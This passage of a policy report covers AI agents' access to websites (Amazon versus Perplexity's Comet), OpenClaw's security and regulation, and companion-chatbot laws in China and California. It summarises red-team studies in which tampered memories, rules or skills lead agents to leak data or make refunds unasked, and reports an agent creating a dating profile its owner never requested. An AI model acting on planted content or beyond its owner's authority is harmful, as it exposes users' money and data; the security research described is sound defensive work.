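Under the first, delegation, a person who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. Someone who acts for another person exercises that person's right and doesn't need their own. If a relative makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient, for example, a hospital that ignores the relative overrides the patient. Similarly, a shop that admits a customer should normally admit her authorised agent, as long as the agent does only what she could do herself. This presumption is strong, but good enough reasons can defeat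 it.

Under the second principle, transparency, agents should identify themselves and show who authorised them, and websites should disclose which agents they block and why. Where a person could browse anonymously, an agent would need to show only that somebody had authorised it.

The third is proportionate restriction. A website may restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, supported by past incidents or by tests that show how the harm could happen. The restriction must suit its purpose and be no stricter than necessary, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits.

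Websites can already stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, which seems to count against the delegation principle. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend gets something he would otherwise have to pay for, while an AI agent was never going to be a customer. But the company behind the agent can gain a lot. Perplexity could learn from screenshots of a signed-in account what someone buys and what Amazon charges. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting training data during a shopping trip as a breach of the agent's authority. The rule is sensible, but neither the customer nor Amazon can easily see what happens to a screenshot after it reaches Perplexity's servers.

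Amazon could also argue that customers may use its store only on its terms, which include rules about agents. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to screen readers and ad blockers, which people may use even if a website's owner objects. The comparison is strongest for agents that only read pages. An agent that buys things can create work for the shop, which has to handle the return if, for example, the agent orders a keyboard with a French layout by mistake.

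### Applying the principles to Comet

Comet fits the idea of delegation well. A customer with her own Amazon account asks the Assistant to order a keyboard, and it does nothing she couldn't do herself. Buy with Pro fit less well because customers ordered through Perplexity's accounts, some of which had Prime membership, so they were relying on a right that wasn't theirs.

Perplexity fails on transparency because it refused Amazon's repeated requests to identify the agent. Amazon had at least published its conditions for agents and told Perplexity what they were. Perplexity's refusal made commercial sense, though, because Amazon needs a label identifying the Assistant in order to block it. As long as websites can refuse any agent for any reason, developers who identify their agents are the easiest to shut out. A duty to disclose would therefore work much better alongside some limit on blocking.

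Proportionality gives a mixed answer, since Amazon's reasons, and those that website owners generally give, vary in strength.

| Reason for blocking | How well it fits Comet | A milder restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Outside researchers had reported weaknesses, but the Ninth Circuit found little evidence of risk to Amazon | Let the agent browse, but make the customer confirm each purchase |
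| Fraud | An unlabelled agent can look like a thief with a stolen password | Require agents to identify themselves and prove the customer's permission |
| Server costs | Amazon complained about the cost of finding Comet, not of serving it pages | Cap the number of requests, or charge for heavy use |
| Poor shopping experience | Possible, but the customer chose the agent and can stop using it | Warn the customer that prices or delivery dates may be wrong |
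| Lost advertising | Plausible, but Amazon still makes the sale | Charge agents or their makers for access |

Amazon asked the court to keep Perplexity's Comet agent out altogether. On this evidence, a complete ban looks hard to justify if Perplexity identifies the agent, but much easier to justify if it doesn't.

### Who benefits from keeping agents out

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The objection applies to many limits on assistants. A large company can describe almost any barrier as a safety measure, and if customers can use only the shop's own agent, the shop has little reason to let it mention a cheaper product elsewhere.

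Amazon has a motive, but it is hard to prove that the motive explains the ban, and the evidence from its rivals is mixed. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Walmart and Target have been testing ways to work with outside shopping agents, which suggests that a big retailer can manage the risks. But they also want to keep their own role in the transaction, so they aren't giving agents unrestricted access. An Amazon executive quoted by Customer Experience Dive expected to find ways to partner with outside agents, but said that they often showed wrong prices and delivery estimates.

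American competition law offers Perplexity little help. Pattison and colleagues explain that companies have no general duty to aid their competitors. Under one strict test, a company's conduct is illegal only if it would make no economic sense apart from shutting out rivals, and Amazon could cite security as another reason to exclude Perplexity's agent.

Much smaller websites face the same problems, so the site owner's case doesn't depend on Amazon's good faith. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Suppose 100 shoppers each load 10 pages, or 1,000 in total. If five of them switch to agents that load 200 pages each, the total rises to 1,950, almost twice as many pages for the same number of customers. Comet, which works through a visible browser, may generate much less traffic than that, but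 an agent that compares 500 hotels overnight probably doesn't.

Advertising matters more to some sites than to others. If an agent skips the sponsored keyboards, Amazon loses some advertising income but still sells a keyboard. A newspaper whose readers send agents to summarise its articles may have nothing else to sell those readers. News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade body for publishers, filed a brief on Amazon's side. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising is a good enough reason to block agents, since people can already use ad blockers. They hope publishers will license their work or charge agents tiny fees, and they would allow cost-based restrictions in the meantime. They admit they have no full economic plan for a web used mostly by agents. Future fees also wouldn't help a publisher that is losing readers now to pay its current staff.

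The site owner's strongest argument is that it needs to be able to identify software. Pattison and colleagues cite figures from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, showing that programs collecting training data for AI models produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. A website that can't tell the two apart has to admit both or block both. Disguised agents therefore make things worse for honest agents and the customers who want to use them. Requiring agents to identify themselves would give established firms very little advantage, because a startup can add a label as easily as Meta can.

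A fair rule might require every agent to identify itself and require the largest platforms to give a specific, checkable reason for refusing an agent that does. Small shops could still refuse any agent, since their customers can more easily go elsewhere. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could already act against companies that block agents secretly, because hiding the practice may mislead customers. They think a general right of access would need legislation, and they describe Senator Warner's draft bill as very close to their own proposals. Without a new law, each dispute has to go through the courts, and ten months after Amazon sued, no judge had made a final decision on its claims.

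## OpenClaw and assistants that anyone can run

When Amazon objected to Comet, it could write to Perplexity's chief executive and then sue the company. It would struggle to find a comparable recipient for a complaint about OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people install on their own computers. A non-profit foundation looks after the code, but it doesn't run anyone's agent and can't switch one off.

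Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It was a hobby project, written mostly by an AI at his direction, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*. It went through several names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, before he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Two weeks later he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that the foundation would take over the project. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May the project had more than 360,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on GitHub, and that only five projects on the site had more.

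### What the user controls

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs on the user's machine and connects to a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when the user sends a message, the gateway gathers the chat history, the tools the agent may use and any relevant add-ons, known as skills, and passes them to a language model. The user can choose a model hosted by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, or run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

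The agent stores its memories, character, rules and skills in ordinary files. It reads them at the start of each session and rewrites some of them. It can also install new skills or change its own code, so it comes close to the kind of agent that Mitchell and colleagues said nobody should build.

Many limits that work on a company's product depend on the company staying in control of it.

| Limit | Muse or Dots | OpenClaw |
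|---|---|---|
| Delaying the release | The company holds the product back | People already have copies, and the licence lets anyone alter and republish them |
| Approval before sensitive actions | The company can make it compulsory | The user can remove it |
| Correcting a fault | One change on the company's servers reaches everyone | Each installation needs the new version |
| Age checks | The company can check at sign-up | Nobody has to sign up |
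| Withdrawing a dangerous product | The company shuts it down | The foundation can stop publishing it, but existing copies still run |

Defaults still matter because many people never change them. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, was easier to install but left the sandbox for untrusted code off by default.

### What security researchers found

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. They wrote 12 scenarios that could end in harm, such as leaked financial data or an irreversible refund, and tested each with the agent's files intact and again after tampering with them. The tampering usually happened in one session and the harmful action in a later one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing without stopping to ask,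 and they checked for outside proof, such as the arrival of an email. They ran each of four models through 88 test cases five times.

| Attacks that succeeded, by model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files intact | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| False memory added | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Character or rules altered | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
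| Harmful skill installed | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

A false memory could, for example, make an unauthorised refund look like routine business. The researchers did the tampering themselves, so the table shows how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has reached the agent, but not how likely an attacker is to reach it. All four models now have successors, which may resist such attacks better.

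Wang and colleagues then tried some defences. With Sonnet 4.5, a checklist that the agent had to work through before acting cut the success rate of false memories to 17.5%, but harmful skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. A skill can include a program that runs without the model reading it, so a more careful model doesn't help much. Another defence told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or rules. The success rate of tampering fell from 87% to 5%, but the success rate of legitimate updates, such as noting a contact's details, fell from 100% to about 6%. The owner could approve the legitimate updates, but would have even more requests to click through.

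Many owners have also left their installations exposed to the internet. OpenClaw's designers meant the gateway to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but a faulty set-up, a cloud installation or the user's own choice can make it reachable from outside. *ASTELD* (2026) cites counts from late March of about 500,000 exposed installations, with more than 15,000 that an outsider could take over through known faults. A Chinese university's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, puts the number exposed at over 340,000. Both figures are second-hand, and the gap between them suggests that each is only a rough guide.

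Skills give attackers another way in. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone with a GitHub account can publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and that the second most downloaded skill lets agents find and add others by themselves. Researchers at Cisco tested one skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. The university's notice adds that investigators have confirmed several skills as harmful or risky, including some that steal passwords or hand over control of the computer. It also warns that strangers who charge to install OpenClaw could plant something harmful during the installation. None of this reliably shows what share of skills are harmful. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of skills on the registry nearly doubled in 91 days, and it warns against policing the registry by any single scanner's score.

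Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The number is high partly because anyone can read the code, so many people were looking for flaws. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the project's own account of an outside audit in September, which confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The project says it fixed those it could act on, but the fixes protect only people who install the update.

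### China restricts it at work and subsidises it elsewhere

OpenClaw caught on especially fast in China, where cloud companies offered one-click set-up. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* describes a free set-up session, run by the technology company Tencent, that drew everyone from children to retirees. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers had warned that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who can't use a command line.

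On March 10, 2026, China's national cyber emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). The next day Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about installing OpenClaw on office devices. The notices varied, according to ThePrint's version of the story (*China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns*, 2026). Some staff had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Others could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, and one person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Elsewhere, employees only needed prior approval. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, *China moves to curb use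 of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

The public documents are milder, and China did not ban OpenClaw for the general public. On March 15 the National Internet Finance Association advised financial institutions to keep OpenClaw off devices that handle customer data, transfers, risk reviews or transactions (Zhou, 2026, *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector*). A week later the cyber emergency centre and an industry association told individuals to use a separate or isolated machine, withhold administrator rights and keep sensitive data away from the agent (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

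Meanwhile, local governments were offering money. On March 7, Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026), which propose free installation at "lobster service zones", named after the program's logo, and up to 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for work such as contributing important code or building skills for local industries. Companies that bought or built OpenClaw systems could reclaim up to 40% of the cost. The draft also offers up to 10 million yuan in exchange for a stake in the company, which Fortune (2026) described as grants. A zone in Wuxi, near Shanghai, drafted 12 policies worth up to 5 million yuan each (Cang, 2026, *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project*).

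The two policies are more compatible than they seem, because the restrictions covered the state's own computers, while the subsidies went to businesses that might build an industry. The restrictions also required no cooperation from Steinberger or the foundation, since an employer owns the machines, runs the network and can discipline staff. The workplace is therefore one of the few places where anyone can enforce a rule against free software, but such a rule doesn't apply to the retiree who went home from Tencent's session with an agent on her laptop.

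### Open-source projects that refuse agents

The same problem affects volunteers who maintain free software, because other people's agents send them code to review. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for rules on AI in the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub. They found rules in 245 projects, added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 by hand. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 30 policies and agreed on 90% of their judgements.

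Most of the policies (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 14.9% forbid it. Two-thirds require close human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. Only 26 of the measures against low-quality AI work were bans on autonomous agents, which would be about 9% of the policies if each ban came from a different one. Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents remain "largely forbidden". Their count doesn't support this, although projects that require close human involvement also in effect exclude unsupervised agents.

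Several bans name OpenClaw. Starship, a tool for customising the command line, prohibits contributions from it or "any other unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop". The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models at home, includes instructions for the agent itself to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. These instructions use the same weakness as prompt injection, though for an honest purpose, and work only if the agent obeys.

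A project doesn't have to rely on contributors obeying its rules, because a maintainer must accept any code before it goes in. Maintainers can close a submission unread or ban the account, and many policies list both as penalties. The rules of Requests, a widely used Python library, ban accounts that behave like bots "whether they belong to a human or not", so maintainers don't have to prove which they are dealing with. Hora and colleagues didn't measure whether any of these rules reduce bad submissions, and they point out that bans may also put off legitimate contributors.

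### Would rules on companies drive people to free software?

A company facing a new rule on personal agents could object that its customers will move to OpenClaw, where nobody enforces anything. Whether that would defeat the rule depends on how many people would move and how much worse off they would be.

Suppose 2% of people who use commercial agents suffer a serious loss each year. A rule cuts that to 1%, but some users find the product so annoying that they switch to free software, where the rate is 10%. The rule then does more harm than good if more than one user in nine switches. If the rate for free software is only 3%, more than half would have to switch.

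There is little evidence on either number. OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, before Muse or Dots existed, so its early users weren't escaping rules on those products. They wanted what it could do and accepted the risk, and people like that might well leave an assistant that a law had made less useful. In Chinese banking, though, more controlled products followed the restrictions. *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026) reports that two state-owned banks launched their own agents, at least one with added security. But bank clerks can lose their jobs for ignoring the rules, a risk that private customers don't face.

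A company's version is not always safer either. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested attacks on OpenClaw and five products derived from it.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 16.0% |
| OpenClaw | 19.4% |
| ArkClaw | 29.6% |
| KimiClaw | 40.8% |
| AutoClaw | 49.5% |
| QClaw | 54.9% |

Four of the five did worse than the free program. The results don't cover Muse or Dots, which might do better, but they suggest that switching to OpenClaw doesn't always make users less safe.

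The inconvenience of running an assistant also limits how many people will switch. Most people won't maintain a program like this for long, and those who choose a one-click version are again relying on a company that a regulator can reach. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that make an assistant much less useful. It is weak against rules requiring an agent to identify itself to strangers or its maker to honour its advertised safeguards, since hardly anyone would give up a convenient product over those.

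### Rules that could reach an agent at home

An agent on a home computer still depends on other people's services, and a law could put duties on those services instead. Model hosts are an obvious candidate. If someone's OpenClaw runs on Claude or GPT, every step of the Lisbon booking passes through Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers, and the company can suspend the account. But the host sees only the text it is sent, so it can't confirm that the sandbox is on, and an altered copy of OpenClaw could falsely report that it is. To spot misuse, the host would also have to inspect a lot of private correspondence. Unless the law also controlled computing power, such duties would not affect someone who already has an open-weight model and a machine to run it on.

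Companies that rent out ready-made OpenClaw installations are a better target for regulation. Under the March guidelines, Chinese cloud providers should assess security and strengthen basic protection on the machines they rent out. A binding version could require them to close every new installation to outsiders by default. This would remove one of the causes of the exposed installations that researchers counted, without requiring customers to do anything. It would not cover people who run OpenClaw on their own computers at home.

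Rules for phone app stores would miss OpenClaw almost entirely, since people get it from GitHub. The skills registry works more like an app store. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% of its skills received 46.93% of downloads, so carefully reviewing only those skills would cover nearly half of all downloads from the registry. A harmful skill could still do damage before it became popular enough for review. Review would also miss skills that users install from elsewhere or that the agent writes itself.

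Payment firms can protect customers' money regardless of what software initiates a payment. A bank could require confirmation for payments above £100, or offer a low-limit card for agents, without knowing that the customer runs OpenClaw. The confirmation has to reach the person, so a code sent by text message is a poor check on an agent that reads its owner's messages. Payment rules also don't prevent other kinds of harm, such as a leaked email or a deleted folder.

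Holding users liable seems natural, because they installed the program, chose the model and granted the permissions. Of the 281 open-source project policies, 43.4% already hold the human contributor accountable and none states the opposite. A court could ask whether the user took reasonable precautions, and the Chinese advice to isolate the machine and withhold administrator rights would be a fair starting point. Such a rule would give careless owners a reason to secure their assistants, and it would cover people who use open-weight models at home, whom rules on hosts can't reach.

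Holding the owner liable would work less well after an attack, when the owner may be a victim too, or when the owner is abroad, has no money or can't be traced. It can also be unclear what the owner authorised. In February a student found that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. He had set it up to explore its abilities and connect to platforms for agents, but hadn't asked it to find him a date. If the agent had misled someone, it would be hard to decide how much he was at fault. Making owners pay regardless of fault might deter careful users as well as careless ones.

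Holding an owner liable requires tracing the agent to a person. In May 2026 three Chinese authorities issued joint opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The authorities propose to "explore" registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and record their developers and abilities. So far this is a plan for research and standards, and registration is not required. The authorities also want users to keep the final decision over what an agent does, and they mention recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. A recall would be hard to carry out on a program that people have already copied.

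Identification would help with honest users. A shop could admit a registered agent and easily find its owner if the agent made 50 fake reservations. But anyone who controls the code can remove the label, so registration would work only if shops and other services turned away agents without one. A company can do this when agents send requests through its official channel, because it can demand credentials there. An agent that uses a browser through its owner's account, as Comet does, is harder to spot. A website could catch it only by testing everybody, including customers who have never used an agent.

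## China's and California's rules for companion chatbots

An assistant can harm its user through conversation alone. Lawmakers worry most about companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, and have regulated them sooner than personal agents. California passed its first law on them in October 2025 and a stricter one for children in September 2026. China's national rules took effect in July 2026. Many people confide in a general assistant instead of a product sold as a companion, so both governments also had to decide to what extent their rules should cover general assistants.

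### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on December 27, 2025. It and four other departments issued the final Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15. City-Yuwa (2026), a Japanese law firm, has translated them in full.

The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to offer the Chinese public ongoing emotional interaction. A provider may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or get them addicted. It also may not pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold them there.

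The legal scholar Zhang Linghan argued for such limits in a Chinese magazine interview, which Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* summarises. She said people who invest emotionally in these services can easily come to depend on them, and then get worse at settling conflicts and forming deep relationships with other people.

The regulators changed a good deal between the draft and the final text.

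| Matter | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate people and interact with users emotionally | Only services with *ongoing* emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work and study tools are exempt if they have none |
| Children | A guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18; a guardian must consent to other human-like services for children under 14 |
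| Talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider steps in with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Older people | No imitating an older user's relatives | Guidance, clear warnings and prompt answers to requests for help |
| Two hours of continuous use | A reminder to pause | A reminder every two hours to keep an eye on the time |
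| Training models on conversations | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers |

The rules for children became stricter, and most of the others became looser. Dropping the requirement that staff take over some conversations probably made the biggest practical difference. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, staff at a service with 100 million weekly users would need to take over conversations with 150,000 people a week.

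In the translated text of China's rules, the two-hour reminder applies to all users. Dependent users must also get a prominent reminder that they are reading AI output. Sixth Tone and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead describe the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who seem dependent.

Providers must file a safety assessment with the provincial regulator when they launch such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment exists. The fines are trivial for a company like ByteDance, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

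On July 15, ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their general assistants, Doubao and Qianwen, without waiting for an order. Tencent had removed its own two weeks earlier. According to Quartz (2026), users had been able to give these assistants a lasting identity, such as a boyfriend or a study tutor. The Measures forbid virtual partners only for minors, but the companies removed the features for adults too. ByteDance directed its users to Maoxiang, a separate app for AI characters, and gave them three months to move their data.

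### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires much less of companies but lets users sue them. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

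If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it isn't. To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. They must also warn every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

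Three further duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must tell her that she is talking to an AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling her to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, California's law was the first on companion chatbots to include protections designed for minors.

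SB 243 does not require operators to address dependence, and it still allows a 15-year-old to have a virtual boyfriend. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have gone further by keeping children from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from these products altogether.

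A year later he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company that fails to act can be held liable. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version also lists measures against advertising during conversations and "overly sycophantic responses" to children.

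OpenAI supported SB 1119. According to a California Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties too prescriptive, and another group argued that the costs would fall hardest on startups. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in May, before the later amendments.

### A 15-year-old who talks to an assistant for four hours a night

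Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to a general-purpose assistant from eight until midnight every night. Some of the conversation is about homework, but most of it is about her day, and she has told the assistant that it's her best friend.

| Question | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply to this assistant? | Yes, if it offers ongoing emotional interaction | Probably, because it is able to meet social needs |
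| Must the company find out her age? | Yes, while protecting her privacy | No |
| Does she need a parent's consent? | No, because she is over 13 | No |
| How many reminders does she get? | One after two hours, and another if she goes past four | One after three hours, if the company knows she is a minor |
| May it play her boyfriend? | No | Yes, within the limits on sexual content |
| What if she becomes dependent on it? | It must remind her prominently that it is AI | No duty |
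| What if she talks about suicide? | The company must help and contact her parents or emergency contact | The company must refer her to a crisis service |
| Who can enforce the rules? | Regulators | Anyone injured by a violation |

Under either set of rules, a girl could keep chatting until midnight. China's rules require the special mode for minors to offer a time-limit setting, but they don't impose a fixed cap. Neither text defines how long a break must be to restart the clock for reminders, so if she stops for ten minutes to brush her teeth, she might never see a reminder.

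The difference between China's and California's rules on age matters most in California. If a minor gives a false birth date when she signs up, the company may not "know" her age, in which case it owes her only what it owes an adult. A company that avoids finding out its users' ages therefore has fewer duties than one that checks.

But the right to sue could make California's weaker duties more expensive to ignore. If a company knew a user's age and left out the reminder on 30 nights, and a court counted each night as a violation, that one user alone could claim $30,000, about the same as China's maximum fine. She would first have to prove that the missing reminders injured her, which would be difficult.

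SB 1119 affects her more than SB 243 did, because it adds time limits and the alert to parents. An alert could save her life if she is in danger, but it could also stop her confiding in anything if she is afraid of a parent. China's rule partly addresses this by letting the company contact either a guardian or an emergency contact.

### Federal bills and the executive order

Other states are legislating too. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported in June that New York's legislature had passed a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

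The US House of Representatives approved a package of online safety measures for children by a large majority in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

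Individual senators have proposed narrower bills. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would ban chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves or having romantic interactions with them, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

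On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The draft must not override state laws on child safety.

The exemption restricts only the proposed federal law, and the order doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. SB 243's suicide protocol and duty to disclose also protect adults, so a federal law could override those parts while sparing the rest. The order itself can't override any state law; only Congress or a court could.

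### What trials have found

Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent, because participants are assigned a chatbot at random, whether or not they are already lonely. In 2025 researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published one of the largest, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues). In the trial, 981 adults used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and asked them to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

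The differences between the groups were small and mixed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The finding that attracted most attention was that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so the trial can't show whether heavy use caused these differences. It also can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because every group had one.

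*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include such a comparison. Some of its 183 participants chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day over three weeks, while the others played word games. The researchers found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

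In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues tested chatbots with 3,532 participants. They adjusted the models' internal workings to make them seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, much as Boddy and Joseph hope to adjust agency. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. The study is the best support so far for China's rule against cultivating dependence, because it shows that a developer's choices affect how attached people become.

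Other experiments have found benefits from companions. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that a short chat with one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The results are compatible, because a conversation can ease loneliness for an evening without having any effect over a month.

None of these trials reproduces the 15-year-old's situation. They studied adults, and use in the companion trial was ten minutes a day, compared with the 15-year-old's four hours a night. It would be unethical to assign children to four hours a night, but a company could randomly remind half its teenage users after one hour and the other half after three, then compare how long they stayed and how well they slept. Lawmakers chose two hours in China and three in California without results from such an experiment, and the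 existing trials provide no reason to think that either reminder works.

### Surveys, and why they can't settle the question

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can have relied on AI alone.

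The link between AI use and loneliness could arise in several ways. Talking to an AI may take up time that people would have spent with friends. People who are already lonely may turn to AI. Or something else, such as moving to a new city or being bullied, may lead to both.

To see how large a gap the second explanation can produce, suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, that they are twice as likely as the others to use an AI companion, and that the companion has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

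| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 110 | 220 | 33% |
| Don't use one | 90 | 580 | 13% |

Users are two and a half times as likely as non-users to be lonely, although the companion has made nobody lonelier. Surveying the same teenagers again a year later could show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first, but it couldn't rule out the bullying as an explanation.

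*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a girl in Colorado who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Such cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death, or whether a particular child would otherwise have lived. But the harm is so grave that a precaution with little burden doesn't need proof of a high rate. This favours China's and California's crisis protocols, which interrupt only conversations that have already become alarming. A cap on everyone's hours affects many more children, so it needs better evidence than is now available.

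### Free speech

American critics can argue that conversation with a chatbot is speech, and that the First Amendment protects both what a teenager reads and writes and what a company publishes. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed at best a correlation with aggression. California's time limits could face the same problem if a court sees them as limits on speech, since the evidence on heavy use is also mostly correlational.

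Courts haven't decided how far the comparison holds. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The same year, the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites because states may keep sexual material from children, but that reasoning doesn't cover nonsexual conversations.

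SB 243 is easier to defend than a time limit because it mostly requires companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human and to direct people in danger to help. Courts have long accepted duties to disclose facts more readily than restrictions on speech.

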